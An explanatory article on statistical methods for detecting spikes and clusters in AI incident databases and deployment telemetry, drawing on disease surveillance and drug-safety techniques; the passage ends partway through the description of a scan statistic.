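# Detecting spikes and anomalies in AI incident reports and deployment telemetry

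## What is counted and what a spike means

Detecting spikes and anomalies in AI incidents means comparing the number of harms or malfunctions in a record with the number expected if nothing had changed, then working out why they differ. The record may be a public collection of incident reports, in which anyone can report that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or it may be deployment telemetry, the data a running AI service produces about its own use: conversations, tool calls, errors, refusals and user feedback. Most of the methods come from epidemiologists, drug regulators and aviation authorities, who have long done this with their own records.

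The AI Incident Database (AIID), the best-known public series in the field, shows the difficulty. This open archive, which started in 2020, holds 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. That is a 55 percent rise in a series that stayed under 100 incidents a year until 2022.

The 2025 increase in recorded incidents may reflect more harm from AI. But people also used AI more, which would produce more incidents even if the systems were no worse, and journalists and editors may have caught a larger share of what happened. Other figures are mixed. In a survey that the AI Index ran with the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organizations reporting any AI incident was 8 percent in both years, but within that small group, the share reporting three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent.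 The OECD, an intergovernmental body that runs a separate monitor of AI news, observes that incidents have been getting more media attention while falling as a share of all AI news. These findings can all be true because each figure counts something different.

### Who writes the record, and what it stands for

AIID's editors work from public documents, mostly news stories. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Editors test this by asking whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system. They record allegations and do not rule on whether they are true.

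In the AI Incident Database (AIID), each source document is a report, and each event has a numbered entry, or incident ID, with a summary written by an editor. A second newspaper story or a later lawsuit about the same event joins the existing entry. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reported more than 5,000 reports by January 2026, and the *AI Incident Roundup* for the three months to that January (Atherton, 2026) ended at incident 1361, which makes between three and four reports per incident. Anyone who counts reports instead of incidents will see a spike whenever many outlets cover one event.

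Some harms don't fit the existing categories well. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed two more kinds of entry. An "issue" is a risk of harm with no event yet, and a "variant" is a further incident from a system that keeps producing similar ones. The number of entries for a recurring failure therefore depends partly on editorial decisions.

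Entries also differ in how much harm they represent. In the AI Incident Database (AIID), incident 1825 is an autonomous bus that hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, and hurt nobody, while incident 1824 is a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) identifies two AIID entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025 about conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm. It estimates that those entries represent two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nine of the twelve entries were individual cases or safety tests, so presumably almost all of the 2025 estimate comes from the other three, which were composite accounts. One of those three drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

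The yearly totals also change after publication, because editors date an entry by the event where they can, not by the day they add it. Of the 148 entries in Atherton's (2026) *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July 2026, about forty are dated 2025 and four are dated 2024. The 2025 total was therefore still growing well after Stanford HAI printed 362, and the size of the rise depends on when someone counts.

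The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) builds its records with software, while AIID uses editors. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service first groups articles about the same occurrence into "events". Language models then label each AI-related event as an incident (actual harm), a hazard (potential harm) or unrelated, label the individual articles in the same way, and keep the majority label. Finally, the software compares each new event with the ten most similar existing ones and merges those that match. One AIM record therefore represents a cluster of news articles. The software adds articles to an event for four days, and later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event, so a long trial could produce several records. The OECD switched to this method in November 2024 and began relabeling older entries to match.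 Until that work is complete, a series that crosses that month mixes two ways of counting.

AIM counts incidents much more broadly than AIID. Its peak month, January 2026, had 435 incidents, more than AIID has for all of 2025. Both sources show a rising count, which is some evidence of a real increase, but both depend on what the press covers. Two other websites show the same upward curve as AIID, but they add no independent evidence because they use AIID's data. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using language models to classify AIID's entries, and Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) republishes the AIID series by way of the AI Index.

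Researchers can also collect social media posts in which users describe or screenshot a system's misbehavior. Each post is one record, written by the user and visible to anyone with access to the platform. One incident can produce a huge number of posts. Stanford HAI recounts that after a single update to xAI's chatbot Grok in July 2025, screenshots of its antisemitic output spread across X within hours.

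A company writes each mandatory filing to report one event above a legal threshold, and a regulator reads it. The public often can't read these filings. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the EU's AI Act nor the California and New York laws on frontier developers require their publication. They recommend taking the harm count directly from authoritative filings where those are available, as they are for vehicle crashes.

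Unlike all of these, telemetry doesn't depend on someone deciding that something went wrong. The service's software writes a record every time someone uses it, and each record is a conversation, an error, a refusal or a click on a thumbs-down button. Telemetry therefore includes uneventful uses as well as bad ones, which a news archive can't do. However, it lacks the events outside the service that a news archive can include. For example, a log may contain a question about a drug dose and the reply, but not how much of the drug the user then took. A person or a grader (a language model that labels transcripts by a fixed written rubric) has to judge which conversations look harmful.

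The developer or the deployer (the organization that puts the system to use) holds this data, and outsiders see what it chooses to release. McGregor writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that many companies collect "incident analogues" such as complaints and bug reports. The companies have a strong reason to keep these private, since a plaintiff's lawyer could use a written record of harms in court.

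### Three factors in every count

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw incident count mixes together at least three things: how much people use the systems, how often a given amount of use leads to harm, and how likely a harm is to end up in the record. Written as a product:

**expected reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting probability**

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or conversations held. Reporting probability is the chance that an incident is noticed, reported and recorded. It depends on every step from a victim realizing that an AI system was involved to an editor accepting the entry, and it changes with press attention, reporting law and editorial effort.

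Suppose a chatbot service holds a million conversations in a year, one in a thousand does harm, and one in ten of those harms is reported to a database. The database gets 100 reports that year and 155 the next. Here are four ways that could happen.

| What changed | Conversations | Harms per 1,000 | Share reported | Harms that happened | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first year) | 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
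| More use | 1,550,000 | 1.00 | 10% | 1,550 | 155 |
| More harmful system | 1,000,000 | 1.55 | 10% | 1,550 | 155 |
| More reporting | 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 15.5% | 1,000 | 155 |
| Twice the use, safer system | 2,000,000 | 0.775 | 10% | 1,550 | 155 |

In the "more reporting" row, no additional people were harmed. In the last row, the system became 22.5 percent safer per conversation, yet reports still rose by 55 percent. Growth of about 16 percent in each factor would give the same total. Because the count is the product of three unknowns, statistical analysis of the count alone cannot separate them. Separating them requires outside information about at least two.

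Exposure surely grew in 2025. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports the Index's findings that 88 percent of surveyed firms use AI and that generative AI reached 53 percent of the population within three years. But these figures measure how many firms and people use AI, not how much they use it, so we can't tell from them how much of the 55 percent rise in reported incidents to attribute to greater exposure.

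Dividing one year's count by the previous year's cancels any factor that stayed the same. If AIID recorded one incident in a thousand in both years, the ratio between the years would be about the same as if it had recorded them all. Low coverage therefore does little damage to a comparison over time, apart from making the numbers small, but a change in coverage makes the comparison unreliable.

### Baselines, chance and alarms

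The product gives the expected number of reports. A **baseline** is the count or rate to expect if nothing has changed. If a hospital has logged about four chatbot errors a month for two years, its baseline is four a month. **Chance variation** is the scatter of actual numbers around the baseline when nothing has changed, as when the same hospital logs two errors one month and six the next.

The usual starting model for that scatter is the **Poisson distribution**, which describes events that occur independently of one another at a steady average rate. With a baseline of λ events, the probability of seeing exactly k is

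P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the baseline, is the square root of λ. For the hospital, with λ = 4, the chance of eight or more errors in a month is about 5 percent. So its count will double for no reason roughly once in twenty months. A service with a baseline of 400 has a standard deviation of 20, and a chance doubling there is out of the question.

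AI incidents are often not independent, because a single bad update can cause hundreds of failures in a day. Counts then vary more than the Poisson model predicts. Statisticians call this overdispersion, and ignoring it makes ordinary months look like spikes.

A baseline also depends on what "nothing has changed" means. Against a flat baseline of 233, AIID's 362 looks like far more than chance (tested in the next section). But Booth (2026), in TIME, puts the growth in AIID's reports at 50 percent year over year from 2022 to 2024. If that growth had continued at the same rate, about 350 would be expected in 2025, and 362 is well within the scatter. Both baselines are legitimate. The flat one is for testing whether there were more incidents than last year, and the growing one is for testing whether the increase sped up.

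A **spike** is a count or rate that exceeds its baseline by more than chance variation explains, whatever the cause. A detection rule raises an **alarm** when a count crosses the rule's threshold. If a rule raises twenty alarms in a year and six of them mark real rises, out of ten that took place, its **sensitivity**, the share of real rises it detects, is 60 percent. Its **positive predictive value**, the share of alarms that mark real rises, is six in twenty, or 30 percent. Lowering the threshold generally raises sensitivity but reduces positive predictive value. Both measures depend on what the analyst decided to count as real. An alarm set off by a wave of press coverage is true if the target was a rise in reports, but false if the target was a rise in harm.

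### Shapes of anomaly

A sudden jump is only one shape an anomaly can take, and a rule that detects one shape well can miss most cases of another. For example, a service might normally get about 20 complaints a month.

A **point anomaly** is a single value far from its neighbors: 20, 19, 61, 21. An outage or a viral screenshot could produce it.

A **cluster** is a group of records that have something in common, such as a place, a product or a span of a few days. The total may not change, as when nine of the 20 complaints concern the same feature of the same app. A cluster can result from how records are collected as easily as from what happened. Fifteen of the 148 entries that AIID added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, which Atherton attributes to a deliberate search back through the local press, prompted by reports of manipulated media around the country's election.

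A **step change** is a lasting move to a new level, as in the series 20, 19, 21, 31, 30, 32. The date of the move is called a changepoint. A new model version is an obvious possible cause, but a new counting method, such as the OECD's in November 2024, can produce the same pattern.

**Slow drift** is the hardest to notice. At 2 percent growth a month, complaints rise from 20 to 20.4 in the first month, a change too small to see against a standard deviation of about 4.5. After 22 months they are up 55 percent. A rule that compares each month only with the previous one will almost certainly miss this, but comparing with the level two years earlier has a good chance of catching it.

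## Testing whether one count has risen

The simplest test compares two totals, such as AIID's 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a ratio of 1.55. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution, the natural logarithm of that ratio has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of

√(1/233 + 1/362) = 0.084

A 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true ratios compatible with the data, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the logarithm of the observed ratio. Converted back to ratios, it runs from about 1.32 to 1.83. The whole range lies above 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the rise if the Poisson model holds.

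Treating the incidents as coin tosses gives the same answer. If the rate was equal in both years, each of the 595 incidents had an even chance of falling in 2025, so the 2025 total should vary like the number of heads in 595 tosses. That number averages 297.5, with a standard deviation of 12.2. The actual total of 362 is more than five standard deviations above the average. If the rates were equal, the odds against a total that high would be over a million to one.

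The interval formula becomes unreliable when either count is below about ten and fails when either is zero, but the coin-toss version still works. If the hospital with the chatbot errors had only two months to compare, with four errors and then eight, twelve tosses would give eight or more heads 19 percent of the time. If the baseline were known to be four errors a month, the chance of eight or more would be only 5 percent. The coin-toss figure is higher because the first month's count is itself uncertain.

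### When incidents arrive in bunches

Both calculations assume that incidents are independent. Suppose they arrive in batches of five, perhaps because editors look into a topic and add everything they find. Then 233 incidents represent only about 47 independent events, and 362 represent about 72. The variance is five times the mean, the standard error grows by a factor of √5, and the interval widens to about 1.08 to 2.24. This interval still excludes 1, but it would include 1 if the variance were a little over seven times the mean.

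Estimating this overdispersion takes a longer history than two totals, and the result depends heavily on what the analyst counts. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, applied disease-surveillance methods to AIID's entries on autonomous vehicles and deepfakes. They say in one place that the variance was 12 to 14 times the mean in both sets. Elsewhere they give a factor of only 1.2 for vehicle incidents counted by the month they happened, and contrast this with counting by report date. The different counting methods probably explain the gap, since 75 vehicle incidents produced 565 reports and a single famous crash can add dozens of reports at once. For deepfakes, the factor was 1.85 after they allowed for the trend, the spread of the software and public attention.

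With a factor of 12, AIID's interval would be 0.88 to 2.75, and the 2025 rise would be indistinguishable from no change. With a factor of 1.85, the interval would be 1.24 to 1.94. The lower factors seem more relevant because AIID's 233 and 362 are counts of incidents. But those factors come from monthly counts of two kinds of incident, and yearly totals vary more than monthly counts suggest if months with many incidents tend to cluster.

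Analysts have two common ways to build overdispersion into a model. A **quasi-Poisson** model multiplies the Poisson variance by a constant φ, as in the example with φ = 5. A **negative binomial** model treats the underlying rate as something that itself varies from period to period, which gives

variance = μ + αμ²

where μ is the mean and α measures how much the rate varies. With α = 0, this is the Poisson model. With α = 0.1, a service that averages four errors a month has a variance of 5.6, hardly different from Poisson. But for a service that averages 400, the standard deviation rises from 20 to 128. Large counts therefore offer much less protection against false alarms than the Poisson formula implies.

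The choice of α can also affect later steps. In their deepfake model, Abraham and colleagues found that α = 0.5 fitted best of the values they tried. They used 1.5 anyway, because low values left too little variation for their next step, a changepoint search. They report that their main finding held at four values from 0.5 to 2.0, which is reassuring, but someone who saw only the final model would not know that 0.5 had fitted better.

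### Control charts and cumulative sums

Someone who monitors a service needs a test to repeat every week or month. The oldest is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart published in 1931 for factory production. As Zareie, Poorolajal and colleagues (2023), in *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model*, describe it, the chart gives an alarm when

y_t − μ > κσ

where y_t is the current count, μ the baseline, σ the standard deviation and κ a number chosen in advance, often 3. For a baseline of 10 complaints a month, the three-sigma limit is 10 + 3√10, or about 19.5.

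The chart treats each month separately, so it can miss a modest rise that lasts. The **cumulative sum**, or CUSUM, adds up the excess over several months:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the month's count and k is a reference value between the baseline rate λ0 and the raised rate λ1 that the analyst wants to detect. Counts above k raise the sum and counts below k lower it, but never below zero. A sum above the threshold h triggers an alarm.

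The best k comes from comparing how probable a count is at each rate. Under the Poisson model, the logarithm of the probability of x at λ1 divided by its probability at λ0 is x ln(λ1/λ0) − (λ1 − λ0). Dividing this by ln(λ1/λ0) leaves x − k, with

k = (λ1 − λ0) / (ln λ1 − ln λ0)

For a baseline of 10 and a target of 15, k = 5/0.405 = 12.33. Here are five months of counts with a threshold of 10.

| Month | Count | Count minus k | CUSUM |
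|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −1.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 16 | 3.67 | 5.34 |
| 4 | 15 | 2.67 | 8.01 |
| 5 | 17 | 4.67 | 12.68 |

The sum passes 10 in the fifth month, although no single month's count comes near 19.5. A sum of 10 means the counts since the sum was last zero are about 58 times as probable at a rate of 15 as at a rate of 10.

Analysts choose h by the **average run length**, the expected number of periods until an alarm. It should be long while nothing has changed and short after a real rise. On the three-sigma chart, a Poisson count with a mean of 10 reaches 20 in 0.35 percent of months, so a false alarm comes about once in 290 months. If the mean rises to 15, the chance of an alarm is 12.5 percent a month and the average wait is eight months. A false alarm can come much sooner than average. With the mean still at 10, the chance of one in the first year is 4 percent.

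Because each month's CUSUM depends on the one before, the threshold is usually chosen by simulating thousands of series at the baseline rate and measuring how long each candidate threshold goes before a false alarm. By a standard approximation, a threshold of 10 in this example gives a false alarm every few hundred months, about as often as the three-sigma chart. But after the rate rises to 15, the CUSUM takes only four to five months on average to signal.

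This advantage depends on knowing the baseline. If the true baseline were 12 instead of 10, there would be a false alarm roughly every two years, by the same approximation. A series that grows steadily, as AIID's does, will eventually trigger any CUSUM with a fixed baseline. One solution is to take the expected count for each month from a regression. *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* compares 21 methods on simulated data, including CUSUMs of this kind.

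### Estimating the baseline from a messy past

Disease counts have seasons, long-term trends and old outbreaks in them, so health agencies have to estimate what "normal" would be this week. In 1996, the statistician Paddy Farrington and colleagues published an algorithm to do this for infection reports in England and Wales. Its later revision, which Noufaily (2013) presented, works in four steps:

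1. Fit a regression to the weekly counts of the past five years: log μ = θ + βt + δ. Here θ is a constant, βt a trend, and δ an adjustment for the time of year, with ten levels. The variance is φμ, so the model allows for overdispersion.
2. Find past weeks with counts far above the fitted values, give them less weight and fit the regression again.
3. Calculate the expected count for the current week, μ0, and an upper limit U that the count should exceed with a probability of only 0.005 if there is no outbreak.
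4. Calculate the exceedance score X = (y0 − μ0) / (U − μ0), where y0 is the current count, and flag the week if X is 1 or more.

The second step matters because old outbreaks raise the baseline and can hide a new one. But giving them too little weight makes the baseline and its variance too low, so ordinary weeks look alarming. The revision reduces a week's weight only if its standardized residual (the distance from the fitted value, adjusted for the expected scatter) is above 2.58, and the reduction grows with the square of the residual.

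The original algorithm calculates U with a correction for the lopsided shape of small counts. Raising Poisson counts to the power 2/3 makes their distribution nearly symmetric, so the limit can use the ordinary normal curve before conversion back:

U = μ0 {1 + (2/3) z √(τ/μ0)}^(3/2)

The number z is 2.58 for a probability of 0.005, and τ combines the overdispersion φ with the uncertainty in μ0. For an expected count of 10, U is 19.2 when τ = 1 and 33 when τ = 5, so a count of 25 would be a clear alarm when τ = 1 but unremarkable when τ = 5. The revised version can instead calculate U from a negative binomial distribution.

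In *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2016), Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues compared the original with two forms of the revision. Real data don't come with a list of true outbreaks, so they built realistic series with outbreaks on known dates. They separated about twenty years of weekly counts for each disease into a baseline and a set of outbreaks, moved the outbreaks forward by a year, and added them back. There were enough cases to do this usefully for 959 diseases.

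| Algorithm | False alarms, share of weeks without an outbreak | Outbreaks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.63% | 57% |
| Revised, normal approximation for U | 0.87% | 53% |
| Revised, negative binomial U | 0.76% | 51% |

The revision halved the false alarms but missed a few more outbreaks. It took over 2.4 weeks on average to detect outbreaks lasting 11 weeks or more, compared with 1.3 weeks for the original. Enki and colleagues preferred the revision on a combined score. Noufaily and Farrington were among those colleagues, so this was not an independent test, and the "outbreaks" were counts that a statistical rule had picked out as extreme. Still, two results seem likely to hold for other data. Every version had a false alarm rate above the intended 0.5 percent, and every version missed around half of the outbreaks that lasted a single week.

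A five-year baseline also doesn't work when conditions change within weeks. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes how England's health agency rebuilt the algorithm during the COVID-19 pandemic. The agency switched to daily counts, adjusted for day of the week instead of season, and used a 42-day baseline ending 15 days before the current date. At first the model adjusted for the number of tests. When schools began mass testing in March 2021, the number of tests jumped and then fell back. Many areas got a red warning because positives had risen as a share of tests, so the team removed the adjustment. They could not measure how many of the alarms were true because nobody knew when the real local rises had occurred.

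AI services have the same problem, because a new model or a new group of users can make last year's data irrelevant. A short baseline adapts faster, but a slow deterioration also becomes part of it sooner. The trend term has a similar effect, because the regression projects steady growth forward and so doesn't flag it.

### A forecast as the baseline

A forecast can replace a seasonal regression for AIID's yearly totals. Elbashir, Kalupahana and Lübbers (2025) fitted a Poisson regression to the totals, giving recent years more weight and allowing the slope to change in 2021. They used a second model to divide each total among seven kinds of risk, and estimated the uncertainty using simulations with negative binomial variation.

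In a test using only data from before each predicted year, the model predicted 91 incidents for 2022, 120 for 2023 and 204 for 2024. The database had 98, 149 and 215. The model's average error was 10.6 percent, compared with 14.3 percent for a simple projection from the previous three years and their growth. But the simple projection was closer in both 2022 and 2023, so the model's lower average error comes entirely from 2024.

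All three predictions were too low, and so was the next one, for 2025. The model predicted a median of 302, even with part of that year's data already available, and Stanford HAI later reported 362. The two sources use slightly different versions of the database (for 2024, Stanford HAI has 233 and the model's data has 215), but growth was also higher than predicted, at 55 percent rather than 40.

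By this model's standard, 2025 is probably not a spike. Elbashir and colleagues adjusted the width of their 90 percent prediction intervals until all three test years fell inside. On average, the intervals were then about 1.7 times as wide as the totals. At that width, an interval around 302 would span some 500 incidents, and 362 would be well within it. The model can therefore detect only a very large jump. Three test years are also too few to show whether a "90 percent" interval covers 90 percent of outcomes.

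The long-range forecast needs even more caution. The model's median for 2030 is 1,902 incidents, with a range of about 1,250 to 2,500. Elbashir and colleagues describe this as a 6- to 11-fold increase, but that is relative to the 2024 total of 215 in their table. Measured from their 2025 forecast, the increase is roughly 4- to 8-fold. Because they built the model so that its totals cannot fall over the forecast period, it isn't evidence that incidents will keep rising.

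### Finding the date of a change

Sometimes the question is when a series moved to a new level. A **changepoint** method divides the series into segments and looks for the division that best balances a close fit against a small number of segments. PELT, short for Pruned Exact Linear Time, is a fast way of finding the best division. It minimizes

total misfit within the segments + ρ × number of changepoints

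where ρ is a penalty that the analyst chooses. The misfit is often the sum of squared distances from each segment's average. The "pruning" consists of dropping candidate dates that can no longer be part of the best answer, which keeps long series manageable.

The monthly complaint counts in the earlier step change were 20, 19, 21, 31, 30 and 32. As one segment, the series has an average of 25.5 and a misfit of 185.5. A changepoint after the third month reduces the misfit to 4, so the method keeps it at any penalty below 181.5. Adding another changepoint between 19 and 21 reduces the misfit by a further 1.5, so with a penalty of 1 the method would also report that meaningless change.

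The number of changepoints is therefore partly the analyst's decision. When Abraham and colleagues ran PELT on their deepfake series with twenty penalties between 0.5 and 10, they got between two and eight segments. They chose three segments, the result at half of the penalties. That rule is reasonable, but its result depends on the range of penalties tried. Two segments appeared at every penalty from 8 to 10, and might have been the most common result if the range had extended to 20. For the vehicle series, they chose the penalty partly by how well the changepoints matched known events, so the match is weak evidence that those events caused the changes.

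PELT in this form also assumes that the average is constant within each segment. When counts grow steadily, that assumption fails, and the method tends to report a series of sudden jumps that never happened.

**Hidden Markov models** assume that the series switches between a few unobserved states, such as "ordinary" and "elevated", each with its own distribution of counts. They use these distributions and the probabilities of moving between states to calculate how likely each state is in each month. Suppose the ordinary rate is 10 a month, the elevated rate is 15, an ordinary month is followed by an elevated one 5 percent of the time, and an elevated month is followed by another 90 percent of the time. If a count of 17 comes after an ordinary month, the probability of the elevated state is only 26 percent. A second 17 the next month raises it to 71 percent.

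That second count also raises the estimate for the first month from 26 to 62 percent. In hindsight, a rise probably began in the first month, but someone watching live had no good reason to raise an alarm then. PELT has the same limitation. With a penalty of 100, it finds no change in the counts 20, 19, 21, 31, because allowing for a change at the single high month improves the fit by only about 91. When the next month comes in at 30, the improvement grows to 132, and the method dates the change to the month before. Published charts with changepoints on the right dates are therefore weak evidence of how soon anyone could have detected the changes. A fair test of live detection has to rerun the method month by month, using only the data available at the time.

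### When most months are empty

Many AI incident series are too sparse for these methods to work well. Abraham and colleagues' vehicle series has 75 incidents in 128 months, with none in 57 percent of the months and no more than four in any month. They fitted a hidden Markov model that assumed normally distributed counts, but its states shrank to single points at the whole numbers in the data, so the model described the list of values instead of any underlying level of risk. They suggest a Poisson version for such data. Their standard time-series model also handled the counts poorly. It forecast 0.8 incidents a month, with an interval from −0.9 to 2.5, which includes impossible negative counts.

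One precaution is to require a minimum count. The algorithms that Enki and colleagues tested raise an alarm only if a disease has had at least five cases in the past four weeks. This prevents an alarm over two cases of a disease that usually has none, but it also rules out early warning of rare and serious events.

A better option is often to measure the time between incidents. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, with an average gap of m days, the chance that the next one arrives within t days is

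1 − e^(−t/m)

The average gap between incidents in the vehicle series is about 52 days. Any given gap has a 5 percent chance of being under 2.7 days, so a series with 74 gaps should have about four that short. Several short gaps in a row are more informative. After any given incident, the chance of three more within 30 days is about 2 percent, so this would still happen once or twice by luck across the whole series. The chance of four more is about 0.3 percent, which makes four a more sensible threshold for an alarm.

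The analyst can run this test on the day an incident occurs, and the result doesn't depend on where one month ends and the next begins. A long gap can also suggest that the rate has fallen. In this series, a gap of more than 156 days has only a 5 percent chance if the rate has not fallen. But the method needs accurate dates and no duplicates, since two entries for the same crash would look like an extremely short gap. It also assumes a steady rate, which is doubtful here because Abraham and colleagues estimate that use of these vehicles grew about a hundredfold over the period. Where mileage is available, measuring gaps in miles instead of days removes much of that problem.

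## Finding clusters inside a pile of reports

The total number of reports can stay level even when something goes wrong. For example, a service might receive its usual 20 complaints, but nine of them concern one feature that normally accounts for two. Analysts look for such clusters by comparing parts of the record with each other.

### Comparing one product with the rest

Drug regulators hold millions of reports of people becoming ill after taking a medicine, but they often don't know how many people took it. Their standard tool is **disproportionality**, a measure of whether a product and a harm appear together in reports more often than their separate totals predict. Here is an invented example with 1,000 reports about AI systems.

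| | Harm X | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All other systems | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, set out the usual formulas. The **proportional reporting ratio** (PRR) divides harm X's share of the reports on system A by its share of the reports on everything else:

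PRR = (20/100) / (50/900) = 3.6

The **reporting odds ratio** (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (20/80) / (50/850) = 4.25

Another approach starts from the count to expect if product and harm were unrelated. System A has a tenth of all reports, so it should have a tenth of the 70 reports of harm X, which is 7. It has 20. The **information component** (IC) is the base-2 logarithm of observed over expected, so zero means no excess and each additional point means a doubling. Analysts often add 0.5 to both numbers, as in *Pituitary-Related Adverse Events and Onset Patterns Caused by Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors*, a study of cancer drugs:

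IC = log2(20.5 / 7.5) = 1.45

Chance is an unlikely explanation. The logarithm of the ROR has a standard error of √(1/20 + 1/80 + 1/50 + 1/850) = 0.29, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.4 to 7.5 for the ROR. A common rule flags a pair when the lower end of the interval is above 1 and there are at least three reports, so it would flag system A for harm X.

The PRR depends on whether it compares products or harms. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) defines it as the product's share of the reports on a harm, divided by its share of the reports on all other harms. For system A, that gives a PRR of 3.32 instead of 3.6, while the ROR is 4.25 either way.

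### Why small counts need shrinkage

Most pairs in a real table have very few reports, which makes simple ratios of observed to expected counts unreliable. Tan and colleagues give the example of a pair with only one report and an expected count of 0.01. Its ratio is 100, compared with 2.9 for system A.

**Bayesian shrinkage** pulls ratios toward 1, on the assumption that most are near it, and pulls less strongly as reports accumulate. The example represents this assumption with a gamma distribution with a mean of 1, which is equivalent to adding 0.5 to both counts. The ratio of 100 shrinks to 1.5/0.51, or 2.94, while System A's ratio falls only from 2.86 to 2.73.

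The single report still has the higher estimate, so an analyst also has to look at the uncertainty. Under the same starting assumption, the 95 percent range is about 0.2 to 9.2 for the single report and 1.7 to 4.0 for system A. A rule that requires the lower end to be above 1 will flag system A but not the single report.

*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes two main forms of shrinkage. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses the Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Network (BCPNN) on the World Health Organization's drug reports. It estimates the IC from a starting assumption that drug and event are independent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a version of the gamma-Poisson shrinker, which William DuMouchel published in 1999. This method estimates its starting assumption from the whole table by fitting a mixture of two gamma distributions,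 typically a large one around 1 for ordinary pairs and a small one for real excesses. If few pairs in the table stand out, it lowers a new high ratio sharply.

Tan and colleagues caution that the gamma-Poisson shrinker doesn't allow for a large excess of empty cells. A table of AI incidents would have many empty cells because many pairs are impossible, such as a driverless car and an invented legal citation.

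### What a high ratio leaves open

None of these measures gives a rate of harm. System A's PRR would be 3.6 whether it had a thousand users or a hundred million. This is partly an advantage, because if use of system A or press coverage of it doubles, reports of all its harms should roughly double and the ratio should stay about the same. But the ratio can shift if a change affects some harms more than others. For example, publicity about harm X on system A in particular will raise it.

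The ratio can even rise because a product has improved. Suppose the developer of system A fixes most of its other faults, and reports of other harms fall from 80 to 20. Harm X now makes up half of the reports on system A, and its PRR is 9, though no more people suffered it than before.

A high ratio doesn't establish a cause either. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of pancreatitis in people who take diabetes drugs. Diabetes itself raises the risk of pancreatitis, so the drugs and the illness would appear together even if the drugs were harmless. The same problem would affect reports of self-harm involving a companion chatbot that attracts people in distress. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to read the individual reports.

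A low ratio can also mislead because of **masking**, in which one heavily reported harm hides others. Suppose a screenshot of system A's offensive jokes goes viral and prompts 400 reports about the jokes. The 20 reports of harm X are now 4 percent of system A's 500 reports, and the PRR falls from 3.6 to 0.72. Reports about another product can also mask a harm. If system B joins the original table with 200 reports, 150 of them about harm X, then harm X's share outside system A rises from 5.6 to 18 percent. System A's PRR falls to 1.1, although system A has not changed.

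*Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* measured masking in the FDA's reports of osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue. The RORs of its 34 control drugs should have been near 1, but their median was 0.16 because a few groups of drugs dominated the osteonecrosis reports. Removing the reports on two of those groups, which made up 58 percent of the cases, raised the median to 0.38. Also removing the reports on glucocorticoids, a class of steroids, raised it to 0.44.

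That may be an extreme case. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* describes important masking as uncommon in large databases and mainly a problem for rarely reported events. But AI incident databases are small and many of the harms in them are rare, so analysts should probably repeat any calculation without the most reported products and harms.

### Scanning for the strongest cluster

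A disproportionality table ignores dates, and someone has to choose its categories in advance. A **scan statistic** instead moves a window of varying size over time, places or categories and finds the position with the most surprising excess. For each window, it compares the observed count c with the expected count μ using a likelihood ratio:

(c/μ)^c × ((C − c)/(C − μ))^(C − c)

Here C is the total count. The ratio measures how much better the data fit a raised rate inside the window than an equal rate everywhere. If nine of 20 complaints fall inside a window where two were expected, the ratio is about 3,400.

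An analyst who tries many windows and keeps the most striking one will find some large ratios by luck. Suppose the service has ten features and each normally gets a tenth of the complaints. In a month with 20 complaints, the chance that a particular feature gets nine or more is about 1 in 17,000. Across ten features and 24 such months, the chance that this happens at least once is about 240 times as large, or 1.4 percent. Multiplying by the number of windows is no longer accurate if they overlap, as they do when the analyst also tries periods of two and three months.

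Scan statistics solve this by simulation. Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues (2005), in *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*, developed a version that needs only the cases themselves, with no figures for the population at risk. They tested it on visits to New York emergency departments:

1. For each postal area and day, multiply the area's share of all cases by the day's total to get the expected count. This is the same reasoning that gave 7 for system A.
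2. Calculate the likelihood ratio for every circle up to 5 km in radius and every period of one to seven days that ends today. Keep the largest.
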